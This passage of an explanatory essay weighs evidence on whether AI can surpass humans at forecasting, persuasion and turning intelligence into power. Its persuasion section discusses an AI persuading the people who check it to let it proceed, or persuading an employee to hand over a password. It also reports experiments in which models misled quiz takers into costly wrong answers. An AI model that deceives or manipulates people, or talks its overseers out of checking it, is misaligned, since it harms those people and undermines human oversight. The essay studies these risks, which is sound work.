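so that always saying 50% gives 50 and perfect foresight gives 100. Repeating the price gives about 70.9, while the superforecasters got 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did clearly better after a correction for the number of tests, although the superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest.

The human figure comes from only 57 market questions with known answers, on which the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market 0.100 (lower is better). A forecaster who was 13 percentage points off the true probability on every question would, on average, score worse than one who gave the true probabilities by about the same margin. So the market was probably some way short of the best possible accuracy, but with so few questions we can't be sure.

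### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus, a company that runs a public forecasting site, holds contests in which people and bots answer the same new questions. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the company's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, Hindustan Times reports. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Questions included how much Brent crude oil would cost and whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars building the winning bot.

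Luck helps whoever comes first in a field of hundreds, and the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes such results as more like exhibition matches than strict contests between people and machines. But its author, who said a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, now thinks they are close.

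The newsletter attributes this mainly to how much the bots can read. In half an hour, a bot can do research that would take the author a week. One read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia, and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. So some of the error that had seemed irreducible probably came from missing evidence that nobody had time to find. The bots still can't open some web pages that people can read. That fault is easy to fix, which suggests that they have not reached their own ceiling.

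Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. It combines each group's forecasts into one, usually by taking the median, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals in each season. A negative score means the bots did worse.

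| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

For yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 70% chance, a gap of 20 points means the bots gave it about 57%, and a gap of 0.26 points means they gave it 69.8%.

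The summer gap was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In spring, when the teams had 99 questions in common, Metaculus calculated a 95% confidence interval for the gap of −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been slightly better or noticeably worse. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could surpass its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

The best human forecasters still have an advantage as individuals. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team stopped helping, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The human "team" is ten separate forecasts that Metaculus combines afterwards, so it may be weaker than ten people who argue with one another. Top forecasters already use AI for research, though, so a bot that draws level with them may be matching people with AI, which Narayanan and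 Kapoor consider the proper comparison.

Betting profits can show that forecasts have room to improve, which a tie in a forecasting contest can't, because a forecaster can profit steadily only if market prices are wrong in a way that someone can detect. Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on $100,000 that its AI was betting on the prediction market Kalshi. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and if thousands of people make risky bets, a few will make huge returns by luck. A record of many small profits across several companies would be more convincing.

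### Reeves, Alexander and the room at the top

Daniel Reeves has argued that forecasters are already close to the limit of how well the future can be predicted. Scott Alexander responds in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) and gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters.

Reeves's evidence is a study he co-wrote in 2010 on American football and film revenues. Prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for football and 6% for films, measured by root mean squared error, a typical size of error that gives large misses extra weight. The football model used only home advantage and the two teams' win-loss records. If a market of well-informed people can hardly improve on that, perhaps the remaining error is due to chance.

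Alexander replies that these percentages make the improvement look smaller than it was. Adding the teams' records to a model that used only home advantage reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points, and using the market instead reduced it by another 0.4. The market's extra information therefore improved the forecast half as much as knowing how good the two teams were. The film model already included how many screens would show each film and how many people were searching for it online, which is enough to tell a Disney blockbuster from an obscure independent film.

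Sport is also unusually hard to predict because organisers try to keep teams evenly matched, for instance by limiting what they can spend on players. Few people would watch a sport if they already knew who would win. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than always saying 50%. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, the professionals' score was 0.13 better. These correspond to scores of 0.21 and 0.12, the best expected scores for predicting coins that land heads 70% and 86% of the time.

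This shows that Reeves's figures for sport don't carry over to politics, though some of the difference comes from easy political questions. For example, almost anyone could be 99% sure that the United States won't bomb Canada next month. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated the point about evenly matched teams. In games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, the typical error was 13.5 points for the model and 13.0 for one of the markets, so the market's advantage was still small.

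The study's weakness is that it compares two methods from 2010. They could have performed similarly because both were near the ceiling, or because both lacked the same information. In matrix multiplication, a long plateau turned out not to be the ceiling.

Alexander then tries to estimate the ceiling on a scale based on Metaculus results.

| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | −20 |
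| Average person | 0 |
| Best ordinary language model | 20 |
| Combined forecast of a crowd | 25 |
| Best specialised AI | 30 |
| Professional forecasters | 35 |
| Best human team, in good conditions | 40–50 |
| Perfect score | 100 |

One estimate puts the maximum at 56, assuming that the best AI will improve on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models in Reeves's study. Another gives 65, assuming that AI will beat Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally good forecasters, by as much as they beat ordinary professionals. A third gives 85, based on the size of the handicap that chess programs can give to grandmasters.

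All three estimates are below the perfect score of 100. The professionals are 65 points short of that score. If the ceiling is 56, they can improve by at most 21 points, so measuring against 100 overstates their room for improvement by a factor of about three.

Alexander calls the numbers approximate and says some relied on rough calculations by AI. The estimate of 65 is especially fragile. It starts with a figure of 50 for Samotsvety, taken from the team's own account of its record, and adds the 15-point gap between Samotsvety and the professionals. A reviewer thought 40 was more realistic, which would reduce the gap to 5 points and the estimate to 45. The method also assumes that the next improvement will be about as large as an earlier one, but the size of one improvement doesn't show how much more is possible.

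To show what these scores would mean in practice, Alexander imagines a market that puts an event at 50% when the event will in fact happen. An AI at the ceiling would on average put it at 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the estimate. These numbers seem disappointing, but they average the cases in which the AI leans the right way with those in which it leans the wrong way. Suppose a calibrated AI always said either 64% or 36% when the market said 50%. For events that happened, its average forecast would be

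0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36% = 54%.

| Alexander's ceiling | Average forecast for events that happen | Forecasts that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% |
| 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% |
| 85 | 62% | 74% or 26% |

Even at the lowest estimate, an AI that bet at even odds would win 64% of its bets. Someone who could do that repeatedly in finance or war would have a large advantage over an opponent who could only guess, but the opponent could match them by using a similar AI.

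### What would separate the two views

People and machines should tie if both have reached the ceiling, but they should also tie for a season or two if machines are overtaking people. Parity therefore fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction and the AI Futures Project's reply equally well. It does make the sceptics' prediction properly testable, which it wasn't when the bots were 20 points behind.

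The most useful next step would be to repeat the Metaculus comparison with several more generations of AI, against professionals who can work as a real team. If the bots led by 10 or 20 points a few years from now, that would show that people were not near the irreducible error in 2025. If scores varied as much as they did in Metaculus's spring results, 99 questions would be enough to detect a true lead of 10 points, but it would take about 1,300 to have a good chance of distinguishing a lead of one or two points from luck. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, which would remove the objection that the human scores are old.

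If the scores stayed level instead, that could also be because language models imitate people. They learn from human writing and often see human forecasts or market prices, which might keep them near the human level. To rule this out, researchers could withhold the prices and train systems on the outcomes of past events. Developers can already give a bot only the information available on some past date, see how it would have done and try again. Human forecasters can't do this because they remember what happened.

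The comparison should also cover longer periods and harder kinds of question. Forecasts in the Metaculus Cup extend about four months ahead, and a forecaster at the company Mantic thinks human judgement still has an advantage in forecasting years ahead. Barak and Edelman would expect even a very good AI's lead to shrink over such long periods.

People who make decisions also need conditional forecasts, meaning forecasts of what will probably happen under each policy they might choose. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts still think the systems are behind the top superforecasters. An AI that matched people on ordinary questions but did far better on conditional ones would be much better at choosing what to do, even though the contests held so far would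 show no lead.

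## Persuasion experiments

However good its forecasts, an AI that doesn't control machines directly has to get people to act on them, because it has no body and no legal standing to own property or sign a contract. It might also have to persuade the people who check it to let it proceed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that persuasion matters, writing in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI will be much easier to control if the worry about superhuman persuasion turns out to be unfounded.

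### What Narayanan and Kapoor predict

They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think humans are already close to the irreducible error at this task, as they are at forecasting.

The condition about self-interest rules out most of the evidence available when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. Many tests only asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, and people lose nothing by changing that answer. Others asked them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any pressure. We can't learn from either kind of test whether an AI could get an employee to hand over a password. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same reservation here as for forecasting, this time about human persuaders' "limited patience".

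*AI is not normal technology* argues that evidence is already falsifying the prediction. It cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, using personal information about its opponents, won most of its debates with people, though they were online workers rather than trained persuaders. It also cites people who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to one. These acts were against the people's interests, but we don't know what they would have done without the chatbot, or whether a human companion would have had the same influence.

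### From parity to large effects

Early experiments found little difference between AI and human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a gap of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Seven of the twelve comparisons tested a single written message, and five used GPT-3-generation models.

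Making models larger didn't seem to help much either. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. A sceptic could reasonably have taken this as a sign of a ceiling on persuasion.

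If there was a ceiling, it applied only to single messages. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about a political issue. Before and after, participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. A conversation shifted ratings 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model.

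Size still brought diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points to a model's effect, so at that rate another 10 points would take roughly two million times as much computation. Other changes were much cheaper:

- Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points.
- Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.
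- A small open model went from about 6 points to 9 when a second model picked the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies. That put it level with one version of GPT-4o.

The researchers estimated a persuasive effect of 15.9 points for the best combination of model, training and instructions, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Developers therefore have ways to make AI more persuasive besides increasing its size, so we can't infer from diminishing returns to size how close it is to a ceiling. The experiment included no human persuaders, so it couldn't show how persuasive people are compared with AI.

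### AI against trained persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in four experiments with 6,923 subjects. In the first three, subjects rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after exchanging typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The table gives each group's effect in points out of 100, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

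| Human persuaders | Number | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament had 1,154 entrants, and roughly the top tenth qualified. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

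Most of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, an increase that could have been due to chance. Longer practice might have helped them more, since Go professionals improved once they could learn from machines.

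The researchers found no good evidence that any individual in the losing human groups beat the AI. The best individual estimate was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. Among subjects who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

The best human persuaders are therefore not at the ceiling on this task when they work alone. At least four more points are possible, because AI has already achieved them using models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken.

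### Speed and the number of facts

The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Slowing the AI also cut the number of factual claims it made, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average effect. The claims didn't have to be true, and subjects were barely more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false.

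This is the sceptics' best result. With the same time and number of words, the AI was no more persuasive than a champion debater, so perhaps the debaters already choose their words about as well as anyone could. Narayanan and Kapoor might also count slow typing as a minor human limitation, like limited patience. But an AI trying to persuade someone in the real world has no reason to slow down, and the attainable ceiling depends on what a persuader can do in practice. A tie also doesn't show that both sides have reached a limit, in persuasion or in forecasting.

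The experiment made things harder for the human persuaders in one respect. Nobody could paste text, and they couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A team with prepared answers might have done better.

Reading speed also limits how much an AI can gain by writing faster. The AI wrote about six and a half replies per conversation at 294 words a reply, or some 1,900 words in total, which take about eight minutes to read at a typical 240 words a minute. Twice as many words would take 16 minutes, longer than the typical conversation lasted. Further gains in persuasion would have to come from better arguments or from people willing to talk for longer.

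### Persuading people to act

People who agree with a policy may still do nothing about it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other.

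The models that changed the most minds differed from those that got the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Most of the AI's extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. An AI's lead over human debaters in changing opinions may therefore not carry over to actions, which this study couldn't test because it included no human persuaders.

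In the fourth experiment in the study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, they increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p. The AI had a large lead over professionals in changing real behaviour, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed this kind of test, in which people make a small gift to a good cause.

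### Tests closer to self-interest

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the prediction. They paid 888 people for correct answers in a quiz. Some worked alone, and the others chatted with a persuader, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

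People working alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did. Claude therefore lowered accuracy about twice as much as the humans did, and the people it misled lost money by believing it. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall advantage over the human persuaders but was better at misleading people.

This is evidence against the prediction, but it isn't very strong. The human persuaders had a financial incentive but no training, and the sums were small. The quiz takers also thought they were choosing the right answer, so they didn't knowingly act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that they meant something harder, such as persuading someone to accept a loss they can see. But most fraud works by hiding the loss, so an AI that was good only at deception could still do a lot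 of harm.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to the model about investments, food supplements or public policy, and others read one-sided information cards. Afterwards they could commit part of a small bonus to what they had chosen. The model was better than the cards at getting people to commit money in the investment task, but not clearly better in the other two. Success in one field may therefore be a poor predictor of success in another. The cards are also a weaker benchmark than a good salesperson would be.

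*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied trust that builds up over a week. Each of 22 volunteers exchanged messages with a trained person and with an AI that they believed was human. At the end, 46% (about ten people) installed a harmless app recommended by the AI, and 18% (four people) installed one recommended by the person. With so few volunteers, the true difference could be much smaller or larger. The paper also reports interviews with people who had worked inside romance-scam gangs. The gangs used chatbots every day but left the final request for money to their most experienced human staff, so at least in 2025, criminals with a great deal to gain seemed to trust people more with the hardest step.

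Results from debt collection also favour people. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned late payers to be called by either people or machines for the first few days. By the fifth day, the machines had collected less than the people, and the gap was 12% of the overdue amount. When people took over the machines' cases, the gap shrank to 0.8% within a month, but it had barely narrowed further a year later.

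The calls date from 2021 and 2022, and the machines used scripts and an obviously synthetic voice, so they are weak evidence of current AI's skill. The more lasting lesson may be that people feel less obligation to a machine. In the first conversation, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise a machine that they would pay than to promise a person, and those who did were less likely to keep their word. If people feel they owe a machine nothing, better arguments may not help it much, though it could pretend to be human or pay a person to make the call. Choi and colleagues also cite a 2019 sales experiment in which a machine's success rate fell by 80% when it began by disclosing that it was a machine. However, labels on AI-written political messages have not so far made them less persuasive.

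### How long the effects last

Most of the change in people's opinions fades. In the 2025 experiments with 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 subjects again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

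This matters a good deal for an AI that wants to change a country's politics, since it would have to keep talking to people. It matters less for an AI that needs someone to act only once, such as an employee handing over a password, because the employee can't undo that by changing their mind a month later.

Talking to the same people repeatedly may not work as well as the first conversation. In the quiz experiment, Claude began about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Liu and colleagues found no such drop for human persuaders. An AI that depended on somebody's help for years would therefore have to be right most of the time, or at least avoid being caught when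 it was wrong.

### Skill, tailoring and numbers

An AI could gain influence by making better arguments, tailoring them to each listener, or talking to millions of people at once. A ceiling on skill would limit the first two, but not the number of people it could talk to.

Tailoring messages to the individual has added little to their persuasive effect so far. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that it increased the effect by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point. But the models had only a subject's opening opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some conditions, a few facts such as age and party. Nobody has run a comparable test with an AI that has read years of someone's private messages.

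The donation experiment gives a rough idea of how much the number of conversations matters. The canvassers held 1,020 conversations and raised about 6.6p more in each than a neutral chat did, or £67 extra in total. An AI with the same skill would raise an extra £66,000 over a million conversations. With the skill the AI showed in the experiment, it would raise an extra £213,000. Its greater skill multiplies the result by about three, while the larger number of conversations multiplies it by almost a thousand. At ten minutes each, a million conversations would take one canvasser about 83 years of full-time work.

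People would have to agree to those conversations, and the subjects in these experiments were paid to take part. Outside a study, few people would spend ten minutes discussing a charity with a stranger's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies much more than its persuasiveness, so attention may limit influence more than skill does.

Asking many people helps an AI most when it needs only one of them to agree. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would agree to a dangerous request. An AI that asked 5,000 people would have a 99% chance of finding at least one who agreed, even if it were no more persuasive than an average human. But any of the thousands who refused could report it.

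### Testing for a ceiling

No experiment has compared AI with the best human persuaders at getting people to make a large sacrifice. The study of expert persuaders didn't include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and it used only text between strangers. Human persuaders may do better face to face, or with someone who already trusts them. A friend's message can work when a stranger's would not, and an AI may struggle to earn that kind of trust.

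Researchers can't ethically let people lose their savings, but they could test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction more closely than they have. They could give each subject £200 to keep, explain plainly that a certain choice would cost them most of it, and have an AI or an experienced salesperson try to talk them into that choice. If hardly anyone gave in to either, that would suggest a low ceiling on this kind of persuasion. If some people did give in, and several generations of AI did no better than the best salespeople while improving at most other things, that would be good evidence of a ceiling near the human level. If the AI's lead over the salespeople grew with each new model, that would be strong evidence against such a ceiling.

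Repeating the slowed-down test with newer models would also be worthwhile. In the first version, the AI needed its speed to beat the debaters. If later models won with 50 words every minute and a half, we would know that even champion debaters could have chosen better things to say.

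## From intelligence to power: experiments, materials and institutions

An AI that could persuade anyone to help it would still have to wait for cells to grow and concrete to set. Many sceptics accept that machines may one day think far better than people, but doubt that this would bring much power, because a lack of intelligence is rarely what slows progress. Mukunda's argument about the uranium plants is an example. Whether the sceptics are right depends on the returns to intelligence, which Dario Amodei has tried to estimate for biology.

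### Amodei's five limits

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and it can order materials and direct experiments through a computer. Amodei doesn't think this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would transform the world within days, but he rejects the view that it would add very little.

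Economists ask how much extra output one more worker or machine brings when everything else stays the same. An air force with more pilots than planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei asks the same question about intelligence and lists five things that could limit the gains from having more of it.

| Limit | Example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on animals take months, and many have to follow one another | Tests on cells that replace tests on animals |
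| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them | A bigger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead | Very little |
| Constraints from humans | Regulation and fear have held back nuclear power | Better rules, or places with different rules |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

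Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back most at the beginning, and less as AI finds ways around them.

Suppose a project takes ten years, five of thinking and five of waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes s times as fast, the project takes 5/s + 5 years.

| Speed of thinking | Length of project |
|---|---|
| As now | 10 years |
| 2 times | 7.5 years |
| 10 times | 5.5 years |
| 100 times | 5.05 years |
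| Instant | 5 years |

Doubling the speed of thought saves two and a half years, while going from a hundredfold speed-up to instant thought saves about 18 days. If the experiments still take five years, a mind vastly better than the one in the fourth row would finish only slightly sooner.

Amodei predicts that biology will go about ten times as fast. To finish the project in one year, an AI would have to cut the waiting from five years to one, even if its own thinking took no time. It could also leave the waiting as it is and run more projects at once. A field that completes one such project a year has five in the laboratory at any time. To complete ten a year, it would need fifty, and so ten times as much laboratory space. Because more projects can run side by side but each still takes a certain time, Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical about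 100 years in one.

He thinks extra intelligence would be very useful in biology because perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool, drives more than half of the field's progress. A small number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

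The CRISPR example is less clear than it looks. Biologists noticed the strange repeated DNA in the 1980s, but it took them until around 2005 to work out, by comparing it with the DNA of known viruses, that it was a defence against them. For much of that time they lacked data as well as insight. Hindsight also makes discoveries look easy, because people overlook the ideas that seemed just as promising and led nowhere. Still, nearly all the facts were available for some years before anyone used CRISPR to edit a gene, and a mind that had read everything might well have saved those years.

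### How much one experiment can teach

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that every intelligent system is limited by knowledge of the world that only observation and experiment can provide. Alexander quotes this argument in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* and answers that each generation of language models has been more capable than the last, and that nobody has a compelling reason to expect the improvement to stop at any particular point. That is a good reply to someone who thinks AI will stay below the human level, but it leaves open how many experiments a more intelligent system would need.

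Choosing tests well can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 chemicals kills a certain bacterium, that each test takes a month, and that a researcher has only one laboratory. Testing the chemicals one by one might take 999 months, or 83 years. The researcher could instead test a mixture of half the chemicals, keep whichever half must contain the right one, and repeat. This would take ten months, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

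A cleverer experimenter needs one month. They give each chemical a different ten-digit binary label and prepare ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every chemical whose label has a one in the first place, the second contains every chemical with a one in the second place, and so on. All ten tests can run at the same time. Each result shows whether the right chemical's label has a one or a zero in the corresponding place, so together the results identify the chemical.

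Ten yes-or-no tests are the fewest that can guarantee an answer, unless the experimenter can already rule out some chemicals. The month can't be shortened unless someone invents a faster test. Real chemicals can also interfere with one another in a mixture. But in this example better thinking removes more than 99% of the waiting, which is fixed in the table about the ten-year project.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor note that AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself for a few hours, whereas self-driving cars took over two decades because developers had to keep every round of testing on real roads safe. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. This comparison makes humans seem to learn faster than they do, because a teenager has already spent 16 years learning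 how objects and people move. Still, it shows that self-driving cars took two decades partly because of how the machines learned.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for experiments on society. A government can't try fifty economic policies on the same country in the same year, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies should not let AI developers run such experiments in large numbers. A better mind could learn more from past policies, but there are few clean comparisons among them.

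### Electricity and the slow factory

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to a changed society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into useful products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often with changes to laws and to how firms work. AI might greatly speed up invention, but the later stages depend on how fast people and organisations change, which has taken decades in the past.

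Their main example comes from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, electricity had little effect on productivity statistics. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that drove all its machines through shafts and belts. Owners who merely replaced that engine with an electric motor gained little. Large gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them.

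Some of that delay came from a failure of imagination, since a clever enough engineer might have designed the right factory in 1885. But owners had buildings that still worked, many places had no reliable supply of power, and nobody had trained the workers. A superintelligence could have provided the design, and perhaps a training manual, but the power lines would still have taken years to build. A new firm that used the design from the start could have undersold its rivals and forced them to follow, so the delay would probably have been shorter than 40 years, though we can't tell by how much.

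Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in the use of AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then, but profits have been slow to follow. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 37% of 1,719 respondents said AI contributed to their operating profits.

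The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the boldest set the pace of adoption. Hospitals, for example, rarely use modern AI to predict sepsis, and they have reason to be careful, since one widely sold tool missed two thirds of cases. But in one survey 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval. The users who matter most in the AI Futures Project's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025.

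The boldest users hardly affect national productivity, because it is an average over millions of firms. They can set the pace in a war or a race between AI companies, where a side that waits 40 years to adopt a technology may not survive that long. The electrification of factories is therefore a good guide to when most workers will notice AI in their pay, but a poor guide to who will control the future.

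### Where the work piles up

If thinking becomes more plentiful and other inputs don't, unfinished work should pile up at the stages that need those inputs. Medicine and software show how this could happen.

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that Microsoft's AI system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, a panel of 21 American and British doctors got 19.9% right, but they had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues.

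This is clear evidence that diagnosis can be better than that of doctors who work alone and without tools, though a hospital team with specialists and reference books would presumably do much better than those doctors. How much a better diagnosis helps patients depends on treatment, and if there were no treatments it would cure nobody. Suppose doctors can cure half of the diseases in such cases. Of 100 patients, the doctors in the test would correctly diagnose about 20 and could cure 10, while the AI's diagnoses would allow about 42 cures.

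New treatments take time to test, however quickly they are found. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company Insilico Medicine found with AI, has to go through trials on patients like any other drug, and such trials often take years.

Amodei has a partial answer. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so that researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. By a common rule of thumb, a trial with two equal groups needs about

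16/d²

patients in each group, where d is the drug's effect in standard deviations. A drug with an effect of 0.1 needs 1,600 patients per group, and one with an effect of 1 needs only 16. If AI found much better drugs, some trials could therefore be far smaller. Covid vaccines, which worked very well, took only about nine months to win approval.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to rare side effects. However well a drug works, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Observing a drug's effects after ten years also takes ten years, though better models of the body might predict some of them.

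Work could also pile up earlier in the process, if AI suggests hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them. The extra hypotheses could still be useful if AI helped choose which ones to test. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year. If one in 20 is correct, it makes a discovery every two years. If AI chose hypotheses from the backlog well enough that one in five was correct, the laboratory would make two discoveries a year, four times as many, without running more tests. It is therefore more useful to ask whether AI can choose this well than how many hypotheses it can produce.

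Williams notes that in 2026 AI systems found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. A flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it, so if AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, known but unrepaired flaws will pile up. Small projects that depend on a few volunteers would probably struggle most.

Narayanan sees something similar in ordinary programming. In a 2026 conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he divides most cognitive work into deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result, with roughly a third of the effort in each. AI now writes most code, but the number of software engineers is still growing because people still choose what to build and are responsible for the result. If anything, he says, that work has expanded to fill the time saved. If writing code took no time and the other two thirds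 stayed the same, engineers would finish only 1.5 times as much work.

Mounk objects that companies designed around AI from the start might also hand it the deciding and the delivering. As far as anyone knows, neither task requires a human brain, so the division into thirds describes present companies better than it describes a limit on AI. The demand for a person to blame when things go wrong may last longer.

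### Whether the cleverest side wins

Even where thinking is the bottleneck, a cleverer mind may not be able to turn its ideas into power of its own. Grace argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* that people get most of their power by buying a share of what society already knows and makes. A person twice as clever as anyone else gets a somewhat larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology that is twice as good. Even with von Neumann working on it, the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years.

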